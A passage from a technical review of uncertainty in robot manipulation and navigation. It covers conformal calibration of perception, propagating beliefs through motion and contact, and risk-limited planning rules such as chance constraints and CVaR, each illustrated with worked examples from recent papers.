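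1. They generated 400 simulated rooms, each 8 m × 8 m with one to five chairs in random places.
2. In each room, they ran the detector from a fixed set of sampled robot states, the same set that the planner uses to build its paths.
3. They found the smallest amount by which the boxes had to grow on every side to enclose all the visible parts of the chairs from every one of those states. This is the room's score, so each room counts as one case.
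4. They chose a threshold that covers at least 85% of new rooms, with 99% confidence that this holds for their particular 400 rooms. This takes roughly the 357th smallest score instead of the 341st.
5. In a new room, the robot enlarges every detected box by the threshold.

In at least 85% of rooms, the enlarged boxes are then correct from all the sampled states at once, so coverage doesn't fall whichever of these states the planner chooses. The robot can also safely combine views by treating a place as occupied only if every view so far has marked it occupied, so the enlarged boxes shrink as the robot walks. The planner stays within known free space and rejects any action that could make a collision unavoidable.

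The threshold was 0.75 m, compared with 0.05 m when Mei and colleagues calibrated the same detector on its average performance over states. In 100 new simulated rooms, the average-calibrated robot mistook part of a chair for free space in 54% of rooms and collided in 14%. The worst-case-calibrated robot did neither. Mei and colleagues then changed the planner to give ten times more weight to the remaining distance to the goal. The average-calibrated robot missed part of a chair in 64% of rooms but collided in only 2%. The worst-case-calibrated robot missed part of a chair in 2% of rooms and still had no collisions.

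The real robot walked through 30 arrangements of four to eight chairs of types not used in calibration. Its thresholds, taken from simulation, were 0.73 m for worst-case calibration and 0.02 m for average calibration. With worst-case calibration, it avoided collisions in 90% of trials. With average calibration, it misjudged free space in every trial and hit a chair in half of them. In 15 more rooms, the robot walked at an average of 1.5 m/s instead of 0.4 m/s. With worst-case calibration, it collided in 20% of these trials and reached the goal in 53.3%. With average calibration, it collided in 66.7% and reached the goal in 33.3%.

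The advantage over average calibration is large, but the trials are too few to confirm the 85% figure. With 27 safe trials out of 30, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 73% to 98%. The 20% collision rate at higher speed is above the 15% limit, but a robot with a true rate of 15% would have at least three collisions in 15 trials about 40% of the time. Strictly, the guarantee does not apply to these rooms, because the calibration rooms were simulated and had at most five chairs. Mei and colleagues used depth data because it differs less between simulation and reality than colour images do.

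Worst-case calibration can make a robot very cautious. When the simulated chairs stood at random angles, the boxes fitted them poorly and the threshold rose to 1.10 m, which sometimes left the robot stuck. Replacing the boxes with a predicted map of occupied space let the robot reach its goal much more often, still without collisions.

### What contact would require

The method concerns navigation, where an enlarged obstacle only makes the robot take a wider path. A gripper has to touch the object, so it cannot treat it as a forbidden zone. It could use the enlarged box to decide where to slow down, but it would also need an upper bound on the distance to the surface, because a finger that stops too early never makes contact.

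Mei and colleagues assume that obstacles do not move, but contact moves objects. The calibration states would have to include close-up views, views blocked by the gripper, and every position the object might reach after a push. A developer would need several hundred arrangements of objects with measured positions, each including the possible results of the robot's actions. The planner would also need a bound on the errors of its contact model.

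### Calibrating by what the camera shows

A single worst-case threshold is large everywhere. Local calibration instead sets a separate threshold for each kind of situation. Marques and Berenson (2026), in *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images*, apply it to motion uncertainty, meaning the error in predicting where a robot will be after its next action. Their method, OCULAR, uses camera images to recognise conditions such as ice:

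1. The software converts a depth image, with a label such as "ice" for each pixel, into a map of the ground ahead.
2. A network compresses the map to six numbers, and the software adds the robot's velocity and the planned action.
3. A decision tree, fitted on 70% of the data, sorts the cases into groups with similar prediction errors.
4. The remaining 30% of the data provide a conformal threshold for each group, which scales the predicted covariance.

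Marques and Berenson tested this on a simulated robot that moves like a sliding puck. Its motion model was correct on normal ground but wrong on slippery ground, where the robot accelerated faster. For each of four maps, OCULAR used calibration data only from the other three. The table gives the results for 90% regions, and its last column compares their size with the smallest scaled region that would reach 90%.

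| Calibration | Data from the test map | Coverage, normal ground | Coverage, slippery ground | Relative size, normal ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 90% | 6% | 1.0 |
| One global threshold | Yes | 100% | 62–72% | 41–53 |
| Local, by position on the map | Yes | 91% | 93–94% | 1.1 |
| Local, by image (OCULAR) | No | 91% | 91–94% | 1.0–1.1 |

The global threshold is far too cautious on normal ground and still too small on slippery ground. The images make the difference. When Marques and Berenson removed them and grouped cases only by velocity and action, the regions on normal ground were about 60 times larger than necessary.

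Better regions also led to better plans. OCULAR reached all its goals without a collision in all 30 runs on every map. The uncalibrated planner did so in at most a third of the runs on any map, and the planner with a global threshold never did, because all its candidate plans appeared to collide. In a more realistic simulation of snowy roads, coverage on the slippery parts was 57% without calibration and 90–91% with OCULAR.

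The guarantee covers only one step ahead. It assumes that the calibration data include some ice and that ice is equally slippery everywhere. Marques and Berenson also assume that the robot detects obstacles perfectly and knows its exact position. They report that some settings of the network and decision tree lead to coverage below the target.

The experiments measured coverage on a regular grid of states, not on the states the planner visited. Because coverage holds within each group, separate thresholds protect against a planner that encounters ice more often than it appears in the calibration data, but not against one that seeks out unusual states within a group. All the experiments were simulations without contact, but the same idea could apply to pushing, where the surface under a box affects how far it slides.

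### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A robot can also stop when an image looks unlike the calibration data. Conformal methods offer a way to set the alarm, and Angelopoulos and colleagues include outlier detection in their textbook. The developer chooses a score for how strange an image is, such as the distance between its features and those of the nearest training image. For a new image,

p = (1 + number of calibration images at least as strange) / (n + 1)

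If the robot stops whenever p is at most 0.05, it stops for no more than 5% of ordinary images. This limits false alarms but does not guarantee that the robot will detect a real change. The test also cannot detect a change that leaves images looking normal, such as a misaligned camera or a false depth reading behind glass. Stopping also selects which images the robot acts on, so the developer should remove calibration images that would trigger the alarm before setting the coverage threshold.

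### No guarantee under arbitrary shift

Mathematically, these remedies only replace one assumption with another. If someone knocks a camera mount sideways by more than the width of the robot's intervals, every image still looks normal, but every interval misses the true position. The only set that contains the true position under every possible change is the set of all positions, which is useless to a planner.

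*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) shows that when conditions shift, coverage can fall by at most the total variation distance between the old and new conditions, which is the largest change in the probability of any event. When the share of glass on the shelf rises from 10% to 50%, this distance is 0.4, so coverage cannot fall from 90% to below 50%. Actual coverage was 61%. But the paper also notes that the distance is impractical to estimate without knowing both distributions.

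Other measures of distance can be more useful. In *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift*, Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025) used the Wasserstein distance to reduce the coverage gap to 3.2% on six datasets, with prediction sets 37% smaller on average than those of a worst-case method. These experimental results do not guarantee the same performance under every change a robot may meet.

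A developer who claims that "this robot collides in at most 15% of rooms" therefore also has to state which rooms they sampled, which states the calibration covered, whether objects may move, and which cases the robot declines. Someone has to check these conditions during use, for example by measuring a known object at the start of each shift and recalibrating after a gel pad or camera is replaced. Where an unnoticed change could cause serious harm, the robot needs a safeguard that does not depend on the perception model, such as a hardware limit on speed or force.

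## Carrying uncertainty forward through motion and contact

A pose estimate applies to the moment when the camera took its picture, but a planner has to judge what will happen after the robot moves. Motion carries the existing errors forward, sometimes enlarging or shrinking them, and adds new ones because motors overshoot and friction varies from place to place. Planners predict the resulting uncertainty with a linearised covariance, sigma points, particles or bounded sets. All four can work well in free space, but contact makes the linearised covariance invalid and the other three harder to use.

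### Four ways to predict a belief

A linearised covariance is the cheapest option. The planner keeps a best guess and a covariance matrix P, and treats the motion as linear near the best guess. Zhong, Golestaneh and Chamzas (2026), in *Terminal Matters*, give the update as

P′ = A P Aᵀ + Q

Each entry of A is the rate at which one component of the next state changes with one component of the current state. Q is the covariance of the errors that the motion adds.

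Suppose a robot slides a box 200 mm in the direction the box faces. The estimate of the box's pose has a standard deviation of 2 mm sideways and 2° (0.035 radians) in heading, and the motion adds sideways errors of 3 mm. Over 200 mm, a heading error of 0.035 radians moves the box 7 mm sideways, so the new sideways variance is

2² + 7² + 3² = 62 mm², a standard deviation of 7.9 mm

This is nearly exact because sine and cosine are nearly linear for small angles. If the heading had a standard deviation of 30°, the box would move only 174 mm forwards on average, since part of the motion would go sideways, but the linearised mean would still be 200 mm.

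The sigma-point method carries uncertainty through the motion model without computing the model's slopes. For a state with n numbers, the planner picks 2n + 1 states whose weighted mean and covariance match the belief, so a six-number pose needs 13. It runs each state through the full motion model and computes the mean and covariance of the results. In the 30° example, three headings (the best guess and 52° to either side) give the correct 174 mm. The result is still a single mean and covariance, so it cannot represent separate possibilities.

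With particles, the planner draws hundreds or thousands of states from the belief and runs each one through the motion model with its own random errors. The resulting cloud can have any shape, but its accuracy improves only with the square root of the number of particles, and it may miss rare outcomes altogether. Enwerem and colleagues use a smooth mixture of normal distributions instead because, they say, a planner cannot follow gradients directly through a particle belief to improve a grasp in small steps.

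Bounded sets represent uncertainty without probabilities. The planner starts with a region that contains the true state, such as a conformal prediction set, and computes a region that contains every state the motion could lead to. This method requires a hard limit on each new error and assumes the worst case at every step. If each of 25 steps adds at most 1 mm of error, the bound grows by 25 mm. If the errors are independent and uniform within that limit, their sum has a standard deviation of only 2.9 mm.

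### Ten millimetres towards the jar

In the jar example, the model puts the glass 10 mm ahead, the true standard deviation is 4 mm, and each millimetre of overshoot adds 2 N. Suppose the planner commands exactly 10 mm of motion. Half the time the glass is farther away than that and the finger never touches it. The rest of the time, the finger presses on the glass with 2 N for each millimetre by which the glass is nearer than expected. With Z as a standard normal variable,

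force = 2 × 4 × max(0, Z) newtons

mean force = 8 / √(2π) = 3.2 N

95th percentile = 8 × 1.645 = 13.2 N

The linear method needs the slope of the force at the best guess, but the force has a kink there, with a slope of 2 N per mm on the contact side and zero on the other. With the contact slope, the predicted force has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 8 N, so half the probability falls on negative forces, as if the glass could pull on the finger. With the free-space slope, the predicted force is zero with no uncertainty.

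| Method | Motion-model runs for a six-number pose | Main assumption | Mean force on the jar | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact answer | – | – | 3.2 N | 13.2 N |
| Linearised, contact slope | 1, plus the slopes | Motion is nearly linear | 0 N | 13.2 N |
| Linearised, free-space slope | 1, plus the slopes | Motion is nearly linear | 0 N | 0 N |
| Sigma points | 13 | A mean and covariance are enough | 2.3 N | 10.8 N |
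| 1,000 particles | 1,000 | The random errors have the right distribution | 3.2 ± 0.15 N | 13.2 ± 0.5 N |
| Bounded set, errors up to 6.6 mm | Depends on the set's shape | Errors never exceed the bound | Not available | At most 13.2 N within the bound |

The contact slope gives the right 95th percentile only because the upper half of its distribution happens to be correct. Sigma points give a more accurate mean, but a normal distribution with their mean and covariance still has a 33% chance of a negative force.

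The linear method still fails when the planner stops short of the glass. If the planner commands 5 mm, the best guess places the finger clearly in free space, so the predicted force is zero. But the finger touches the glass in 11% of cases and presses with more than 8 N in 1.2% of cases.

Even a perfect propagation method needs an accurate standard deviation from the perception model. If the planner uses the reported 2 mm instead of the true 4 mm, every predicted force halves. It then computes a 4% chance of exceeding 7 N, when the actual chance is 19%.

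### When a belief splits or collapses

The force on the jar changes gradually once the finger touches it, but an object's motion can change abruptly. A bottle released slightly too high may land upright or fall over, so its final pose falls into one of two separate groups. *Grounded in Contact* (Kim, Shanthi and colleagues, 2026) trains networks to predict, from a partial 3D view of an object, how a push, pick or place will change its pose. It compares a network that gives one answer and a network that gives one normal distribution with three that can represent several outcomes: a mixture of five normal distributions, a set of probabilities over 512 positions and 512 rotations, and a flow-matching network that generates samples.

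In one simulated case, the gripper grasped a hammer near its head and lifted it. The single-answer network predicted that the hammer would stay on the table. The single normal distribution put its samples between the table and the gripper, where the hammer would have to float. The mixture and the flow-matching network put samples on both real outcomes. Across all four skills tested (two kinds of push, pick and place), the three multi-outcome networks were better than the other two at predicting which outcome would occur.

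Actions that can have two or more distinct outcomes cause more trouble when a plan has several steps, because each step starts from the predicted result of the one before. A planner that averages two possible outcomes may prepare its next grasp for a pose the object never takes. On four simulated sequences of two or three skills, planning with flow matching succeeded most often at nearly every position tolerance. Planning with a single normal distribution did worse than planning with a single predicted outcome on three of the four sequences.

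On a real robot, the single-answer planner predicted that 12 of its 15 chosen picks would succeed, but seven did. All the probabilistic planners succeeded about twice as often, including the one that used a single normal distribution. Predicting any spread of outcomes makes a planner avoid actions whose results vary widely, so the real picks are stronger evidence for planning with a distribution than for any particular shape of distribution. Every model had low success rates on pushing and placing.

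Kim and colleagues also found that the mixture and the network with discrete positions were overconfident about orientation in every test condition, so a network can represent the right outcomes and still give them the wrong spread. A network can also score well on calibration while representing the wrong outcomes, because the study's calibration measure checks the spread of the samples, not which outcomes they cover. It barely penalises a single normal distribution that straddles two outcomes.

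Contact can also concentrate part of a belief at a surface. Suppose the fingertip stops as soon as it touches the jar. After a 10 mm command, the gap between finger and glass is exactly zero half the time and spread over positive values the other half. No normal distribution can put half its probability on a single value. The planner in *Motion Generation With Environmental Constraints* (2026) keeps a contact state alongside each mean and covariance, so one normal distribution does not have to cover both touching and not touching. However, it assumes that the robot always detects its contact state and knows its surroundings perfectly.

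### How contact can shrink uncertainty

Contact can also make an object's position more certain, even if the robot senses nothing. Jankowski, Brudermüller and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Pushing*, illustrate this with a hand that sweeps along a line towards a box. Suppose the box is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 mm, which is a standard deviation of 29 mm. The hand moves from 0 to 80 mm. If the box was in its path, which has a probability of 80%, the box now sits just ahead of the hand. If the box slides up to 5 mm beyond the hand, the new belief is

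80% spread evenly over 80–85 mm, and 20% spread evenly over 80–100 mm

Its standard deviation is 4.2 mm. If the hand sweeps all the way to 100 mm, the standard deviation falls to 1.4 mm, because the push brings every possible starting position to nearly the same end position. Sensing, by contrast, reduces uncertainty by ruling out possible positions.

In two dimensions, whether uncertainty grows or shrinks depends on the shape of the contact. A single round fingertip that pushes a round object slightly off centre sends it sideways, and the error grows. A flat surface keeps the spread about constant. Two fingertips side by side trap the object between them and reduce the spread.

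Jankowski and colleagues built a planner that looks for pushes of the third kind. They represent the belief with 20 particles, each a possible position of the object. Their motion model assumes slow pushing by a stiff robot, so the object moves only as far as it must to avoid overlapping with the hand, along the path that takes the least work against friction. If the hand touches the object, the model also adds a random error with variance V. An object that the hand does not touch stays where it is, with no new error. The predicted variance after one step is

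new variance = variance of the particles after error-free motion + P(contact) × V

The planner can compute this without randomly sampling the error. Sampling would make the same push look good in one evaluation and bad in the next, which makes it harder to find better pushes, and reducing that noise would take many more particles.

The planner compares pushes by their variance gain, which is the new variance divided by the sum of the old variance and V. Suppose the old variance is 100 mm², V is 4 mm² and contact is certain, so the new variance is the particles' spread after the push plus V. A flat push that leaves the spread at 100 mm² has a gain of 104/104 = 1. A one-finger push that increases it to 130 mm² has a gain of 134/104 ≈ 1.29, and a two-finger push that reduces it to 60 mm² has a gain of 64/104 ≈ 0.62. The planner heavily penalises any trajectory whose gain exceeds 1 at any step.

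For long tasks, the planner computes a short push, simulates it with random errors, and computes the next push from the result. The simulated errors keep the particles from merging into a single point. If the particles merged, any further contact would seem only to add error, so the planner would avoid touching the object.

### Pushing without vision or touch

In the first experiment, a robot used the flat side of its hand to push a round object to a target and then back, repeating the same plan without any sensing. The baseline planner used the same motion model but ignored uncertainty. Under its plan, the robot pushed the object in a straight line and lost it after an average of 6.8 repetitions over ten trials. The researchers stopped each of the new planner's ten trials after 40 repetitions because the errors showed no sign of building up.

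The second experiment used two arms with ball-shaped tips to push a bottle, a glass or a can around a circle, following plans that lasted up to 100 seconds. The robot again had no camera or touch feedback while it moved. The trials with the can added wooden cubes in its path and a heavy tool inside it. The arms first closed in around the area where the object might be, then pushed with both tips side by side. Halfway round, they let go and repositioned to avoid colliding. This strategy resulted from the limit on the variance gain and was not programmed in.

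The plans succeeded in 14 of 15 trials (95% confidence interval 68% to 99.8%). The baseline failed all three of its trials, even though the objects started exactly where its planner expected them. If the planners were equally good and the trials were independent, a difference this large would occur in fewer than 1 in 200 such experiments, but trials with the same object are not fully independent.

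The one failure occurred because the glass started too far from its expected position for the arms to enclose it. The method therefore depends on calibrated perception. If the arms enclose two stated standard deviations on either side of the best guess, but the stated standard deviation is half the true one, they miss the object 32% of the time instead of 5%.

Jankowski and colleagues tuned the size of the random errors by hand and did not compare their predicted variances with measured ones. Their results show that the variance gain identifies stable pushes, but it can do this without accurate variances as long as better pushes get lower values. The model assumes that contact never affects the robot's position, so it excludes grasping and pressing against fixed objects. It needs to be given the object's shape, and the experiments used only round objects. A robot can also seek contact to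 find out where something is, which requires a touch sensor.

### A separate threshold for each contact situation

A planner that enforces a limit on risk needs predictions whose coverage someone has checked, and coverage can differ greatly between free motion and contact. Marques, Popov and Berenson (2026), in *Particle-Based Conformal Prediction for Contact-Aware Uncertainty Calibration in Stratified Configuration Spaces*, extend the local calibration of OCULAR, described earlier, to robots that touch things. Their method, CaPTURe, predicts a region for the robot's next configuration, such as a marble's position or the position and tilt of a peg:

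1. The developer records many single steps of the real system. For each one, an approximate motion model generates a small cloud of particles for the next configuration.
2. The score of a step is the distance from the actual next configuration to the particle of middle rank, for example the eighth nearest of 16. It is large when the cloud was in the wrong place.
3. As in OCULAR, a decision tree groups steps with similar scores, and held-out data give a conformal threshold for each group. Besides the current state and the action, the tree uses the contact situation in which the step ended, such as free space, along a wall or in a corner.
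4. During planning, the robot does not know in which contact situation its next step will end. CaPTURe therefore computes a region for every situation, using only configurations that belong to it, and joins the regions together.

The final region excludes impossible configurations, such as a marble inside a wall. It can include both part of a surface and part of the space around it, as a belief at contact must.

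Calibrating separately within groups is called Mondrian conformal prediction. It guarantees group-wise coverage, which here means at least 90% in every group that can occur. The proof applies the rank argument for split conformal prediction within one group. If all the cases are exchangeable, so are the cases in a single group, as long as the developer fixes the groups without using the data that set the thresholds. Overall coverage is an average of the group coverages, so it is also at least 90%.

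The guarantee covers only one step. The second step of a plan starts from a predicted configuration, so it is not exchangeable with the calibration steps, which all started from real ones. In one of their tasks, Marques and colleagues still apply the regions to all six steps of each plan, but they state that this use has no formal guarantee.

### Marbles and pegs

That task is a simulated labyrinth, in which the planner tilts a board to roll a marble past pits. The motion model was deliberately wrong, predicting half the marble's actual acceleration. The table gives the coverage of 90% regions over 427,680 test cases and their average size relative to CaPTURe's.

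| Calibration | Free space | Along a wall | In a corner | Relative size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One global threshold around the particles | 76.4% | 96.4% | 99.0% | 0.71 |
| Local thresholds, normal distribution | 83.4% | 94.4% | 96.5% | 1.48 |
| Local thresholds, no contact labels | 83.7% | 93.1% | 94.8% | 0.86 |
| CaPTURe | 90.0% | 90.2% | 90.6% | 1.00 |

All four methods cover about 90% of cases overall, but with the global threshold, the regions miss the marble 24% of the time in free space and 1% of the time in corners. Contact makes prediction easier here because a wall stops the marble and removes most of the error perpendicular to the wall. The global threshold is too small when the marble is rolling freely, which is when the pits are a danger.

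In 30 runs on each of six maze sections, the marble reached its goal in 91% of runs with CaPTURe, 73% with uncalibrated particles and 71% with the global threshold. With CaPTURe, it still fell into a pit in 27% of runs on the hardest section. Coverage of 90% at each step does not limit the risk over a whole run, and the planner weighs the danger of pits against progress instead of enforcing a limit on that danger.

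In the second task, also in simulation, a robot arm had to insert a 7.99 mm peg into a 9 mm hole. Its movements were 1.5 times as large as the motion model predicted, plus random errors. The contact situation was a list of which of the peg's four corners and four edges were touching something. With the global threshold, coverage was 83.1% in free space and 96.7% in point contact. With CaPTURe, these figures were 91.0% and 90.1%.

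In runs from 50 starting positions, the robot inserted the peg within five seconds 78% of the time with CaPTURe, 48% with each of the three calibrated baselines in the table, and 14% with uncalibrated particles. The difference between 78% and 48% is unlikely to be due to chance. Another version of CaPTURe, which scored each step by its nearest particle, had about 90% coverage in every contact category but succeeded in only 20% of runs. Marques and colleagues attribute this to irregular regions, which made it harder for the planner to tell good actions from bad ones. Correct coverage in each contact category was therefore not enough for good planning. The experiment counted insertions but did not measure excessive forces or damage.

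CaPTURe assumes that the robot knows its current state exactly and also knows the shape and position of everything around it. For a robot that relies on a camera, these are the main unknowns. If the estimated position of the hole is off by 1 mm, about the full clearance of the peg, the software will assign many configurations to the wrong contact situation. The method also uses 70,000 recorded steps for the peg and at least 124,000 for each section of the maze. A simulator can supply these easily, but a real robot that takes one second per step would need more than 19 hours for the peg alone.

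### Learning uncertainty from real pushes

Far fewer trials can be enough when the robot learns a simpler model. Zhong and colleagues had a robot push each of several objects up to 1,000 times, with the side, contact point and distance chosen at random. They then trained a small network to predict how far the object moves and turns, and the variance of each. They trained it on the negative log-likelihood (NLL), like the vision networks that predict a variance. They also assumed that a push has the same effect wherever the object is on the table, which greatly reduces the data needed.

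To test the predicted spread, they repeated each of 100 new pushes ten times. This measures motion uncertainty directly, although a standard deviation estimated from ten repetitions is typically off by about 24%. The network's predictions of spread improved with more training data. It needed more pushes than a network trained only to predict the average motion, but with enough data it predicted the average about as well.

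The planner carries the uncertainty from push to push with a version of the linearised formula adapted to rotations. It then favours plans that end with a small spread close to the goal. Zhong and colleagues justify this with a bound on the chance of ending within a distance r of the goal:

P(within r of the goal) ≥ 1 − (d² + v) / r²

Here d is the distance from the predicted mean to the goal, and v is the sum of the variances. With d = 10 mm, v = 300 mm² and r = 40 mm, the chance is at least 75%. The bound holds for a distribution of any shape, including one that contact has split in two, provided that its mean and variances are correct. However, it can be very loose. If the final position had a normal distribution with equal variances in both directions, the actual chance would be about 98%.

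In simulation and on a real robot, this planner reached the goal more often than planners that minimised only path length. It sometimes chose a longer route to push a toy truck from a more stable side. Carrying the uncertainty forward may account for only part of the gain, because in a simulated car-parking task in the same paper, a simpler version that minimised only the distance from the predicted end point to the goal performed about as well.

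The learned model has two weaknesses near contact. It predicts a separate variance for each component, so it misses correlations between their errors, as when an off-centre push both turns a box and shifts it sideways. It also predicts a single normal distribution for each push. The toy truck and a can lying on its side sometimes roll when the robot pushes them from certain directions. If the same push sometimes makes the object roll and sometimes slide, one normal distribution again puts much of its probability between the two outcomes.

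## Keeping the risk of failure below a limit

A planner that predicts a range of outcomes for each action needs a rule for deciding which risks to accept. It can minimise the average loss, cap the probability of a bad event, limit the average loss over the worst outcomes, or plan for the worst state in a set. The same two grasps can rank differently under these rules, and each rule relies on a different part of the uncertainty estimate.

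### Four rules and two grasps

Let C(s, a) be the cost of action a if the true state is s. The cost could be the peak force on an object. Zhang and colleagues add that safety limits in contact tasks may also apply to how fast the force rises and to the total impulse. The four rules use these quantities:

expected cost = average of C(s, a) over the belief

chance constraint: P(C(s, a) > limit) ≤ δ

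conditional value at risk (CVaR) = average of C(s, a) over the worst fraction 1 − β of outcomes

worst case = largest C(s, a) for any state s in a set S

In the invented example below, an object can withstand 10 N and may be in any of three positions. The upper rows show the peak force in each position, and the lower rows show the results of applying the four rules.

| | Probability | Grasp A | Grasp B |
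|---|---|---|---|
| Object where expected | 94% | 2 N | 5 N |
| Object slightly off | 5% | 12 N | 5 N |
| Object far off | 1% | 12 N | 50 N |
| Expected force | | **2.6 N** | 5.45 N |
| Chance of more than 10 N | | 6% | **1%** |
| CVaR, worst 5% | | **12 N** | 14 N |
| Worst case, first two positions (99% set) | | 12 N | **5 N** |
| Worst case, all three positions | | **12 N** | 50 N |

Grasp A has the lower expected force, but a planner with a 5% limit on the chance of exceeding 10 N would reject A and accept B. A exceeds 10 N more often than B, and the chance constraint ignores the fact that B can reach 50 N while A reaches 12 N. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) accounts for severity, so it favours A. The result of a worst-case analysis depends on which object positions the uncertainty set includes, and a 99% set can leave out the one position in which B crushes the object.

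A limit on CVaR is stricter than the matching chance constraint. If the worst 5% of outcomes average no more than 10 N, the mildest of them cannot exceed 10 N, so the chance of exceeding 10 N is at most 5%. The drawback is that CVaR depends on the far tail of the distribution, where a developer has the least data.

### How far the finger may advance

If the errors are normal, a chance constraint becomes a simple margin. Suppose the planner commands the fingertip to advance a distance a towards the glass jar. The distance to the glass has mean m and standard deviation σ, and the contact stiffness is k. The force exceeds a limit F if the glass is nearer than a − F/k, so the constraint is

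P(distance < a − F/k) = Φ((a − F/k − m) / σ) ≤ δ

Solving for a gives

a ≤ m + F/k − zσ

where z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability δ. For a 1% chance, z is 2.33. With an estimate of 10 mm, an honest standard deviation of 4 mm, a stiffness of 2 N per mm and a limit of 10 N,

a ≤ 10 + 5 − 2.33 × 4 = 5.7 mm

The finger obeys the limit but rarely does its job, because the glass is within 5.7 mm in only about 14% of attempts. (With the misreported 2 mm, the formula would allow 10.3 mm, and the force would exceed 10 N in 12% of attempts.)

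To touch the glass in 99% of attempts, the finger would have to advance at least m + 2.33σ. It can meet both requirements only if

F/k ≥ 2 × 2.33 × σ

The right-hand side is 18.6 mm, but the glass tolerates only 5 mm of overshoot, so no choice of *a* solves the problem. The robot needs a perception error of about 1.1 mm, a fingertip with a stiffness of about 0.54 N per mm, or a force sensor that stops the finger in time.

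The other rules are more cautious in this example. Keeping the average of the worst 1% of forces at or below 10 N allows an advance of 4.3 mm. Keeping the force below 10 N everywhere in a 99% interval, which extends 10.3 mm on either side of the estimate, allows 4.7 mm. The interval is stricter than the chance constraint because half of its 1% miss rate covers cases where the glass is farther away than expected, which are harmless.

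The same margin works in several dimensions. If the state x has mean μ and covariance P, and the safe region is cᵀx + b ≤ 0, the constraint becomes

cᵀμ + b + z √(cᵀPc) ≤ 0

Only the uncertainty perpendicular to the surface affects the required margin. If a position estimate from a camera has a standard deviation of 10 mm along the line of sight and 1 mm sideways, a 1% risk limit requires a margin of 23 mm from a wall facing the camera but only 2.3 mm from a wall parallel to the line of sight.

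### A grasp planner that minimises the worst outcomes

CVaR is harder to compute than a normal margin, but a planner can estimate it from samples with the formula

CVaR = min over η of { η + average of max(C − η, 0) / (1 − β) }

For grasp B in the table, the minimum is at η = 5 N, which gives a CVaR of 5 + (0.01 × 45)/0.05 = 14 N. With a smooth approximation of the maximum, a planner can calculate how CVaR changes with each finger motion and improve the motion in small steps.

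Enwerem and colleagues used this in their grasp planner, whose belief is a mixture of eight normal distributions over the object's pose and contact properties such as friction and stiffness. At each step, the planner does the following:

1. It draws samples from each component of the mixture and adjusts a finger motion to reduce the CVaR of a grasp cost, which combines contact stability, friction and slip.
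2. It discards any motion whose predicted failure probability is above a limit, so it applies a chance constraint as well.
3. It executes the best remaining motion, and a network updates the belief from the new camera, touch and joint readings.

Enwerem and colleagues simulated a robot hand grasping a cube and a box under three distributions of friction. They then applied 28 disturbances, including pushes, twists and sudden drops in friction, and compared the predicted failure probability with the share of disturbances that made the grasps fail. The baseline in the table used a single normal distribution and minimised expected cost.

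| Friction | Mixture with CVaR: predicted | Observed | Single normal: predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate range | 18% | 27% | 22% | 31% |
| Wide range | 28% | 42% | 31% | 44% |
| Either low or high | 54% | 65% | 57% | 64% |

Both planners underestimated the failure rate in every setting, by 9 to 14 percentage points with the mixture and 7 to 13 with the single normal, so the richer belief did not improve calibration. For the wide range, the average prediction would meet a 30% limit on failure, although the observed rate was 42%.

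The predicted and observed figures also measure different things. The predicted figure is the probability that an abstract cost exceeds 5.8, while the observed figure counts failed disturbance tests. Changing the cost threshold would change every prediction, even if the grasps stayed the same. Because the bias is so consistent, fitting the threshold on held-out grasps might remove much of it.

There is little evidence that CVaR itself helped. When Enwerem and colleagues added it to the planner with a single normal distribution, the selected actions did not change, so the results were identical. Out of 24 grasps per setting, the full method achieved one more robust grasp than this baseline in two settings and one fewer in the third. On a real robot, each planner succeeded in all 12 of its trials, which is compatible with any failure rate up to about 22%. The full method was somewhat faster,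 with a median time of 11.5 seconds compared with 14.2.

### Sharing risk over many steps

A limit on risk usually applies to a whole task, but planners often check one step at a time. The simplest link between the two is a sum:

P(failure at any step) ≤ δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₜ

If a task has 20 steps and a total limit of 1%, each step can have a limit of 0.05%, regardless of how the failures are related. This stricter limit raises z from 2.33 to 3.29, so the finger may advance only 1.8 mm towards the jar instead of 5.7 mm.

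The sum can overestimate the total risk because it counts a run once for each step at which it would fail. With a 1% risk at each of 20 steps, the sum is 20%, while the true risk would be about 18% if the failures were independent. But a robot that plans a whole approach from one camera image has the same pose error at every step. If the same 1% of errors causes failure at all 20 steps, the total risk is 1%.

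A planner can reduce this caution in two ways. It can divide the total risk unequally, giving most of it to the steps that need it. Suppose the first 19 steps cross open space, where the robot has room for a 17 mm margin. Those steps need only 0.001% each, which leaves 0.98% for the last step, so the finger can again advance 5.7 mm. The planner can also simulate the entire path many times, drawing one pose error for each run. The fraction of runs that fail accounts for the overlap, but estimating a 1% risk to within about 0.1 percentage points takes about 10,000 runs.

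A robot that replans after each step has to keep track of the risk it has already taken. If it allows a new 1% chance of failure each time it replans, the total chance over 20 steps can reach 20%.

### Planning where perception works

Set-based planners avoid adding up probabilities by finding a region that contains the robot's whole path. This region, called a tube, surrounds the planned path and is wide enough for every error within stated bounds. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2022), in *Safe Output Feedback Motion Planning from Images via Learned Perception Modules*, computed such tubes for robots that rely on a neural network to interpret camera images:

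1. They trained a network to estimate the part of the state visible in a single image, such as a car's position and heading but not its speed.
2. They bounded the network's error near the training data. If the error changes by at most L per unit of distance between states, the error at a new state is at most the error at a training state plus L times the distance between them.
3. They designed a state estimator and a controller that each reduce their own error at a known rate. The estimator combines the network's output with a motion model, which lets it infer speed over time.
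4. The planner builds a path from short random motions. It rejects any motion whose tube touches an obstacle or leaves the trusted domain, the region where the network's error bound, the estimator and the controller are all valid.

In simplified form, the errors obey

rate of change of estimation error ≤ −λₑ × (estimation error) + ε

rate of change of tracking error ≤ −λ_c × (tracking error) + K × (estimation error) + w

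Here λₑ and λ_c are the two correction rates, ε combines the perception error with other disturbances to the estimate, K measures how much an error in the estimate affects the controller, and w is the disturbance to the motion. In the long run, the estimation error is at most ε/λₑ and the tracking error is at most (Kε/λₑ + w)/λ_c. A perception model with less error therefore allows a narrower tube, so the planner can use narrower gaps.

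Chou and colleagues tested the planner in simulation on a car, a quadrotor and a robot arm. The arm's task had 17 state variables: seven joint angles, seven joint speeds, and three angles for the unknown orientation of a rubber duck in its gripper. The planner had to find a motion after which the estimate of each duck angle was within 0.1 radians (5.7°) of its true value.

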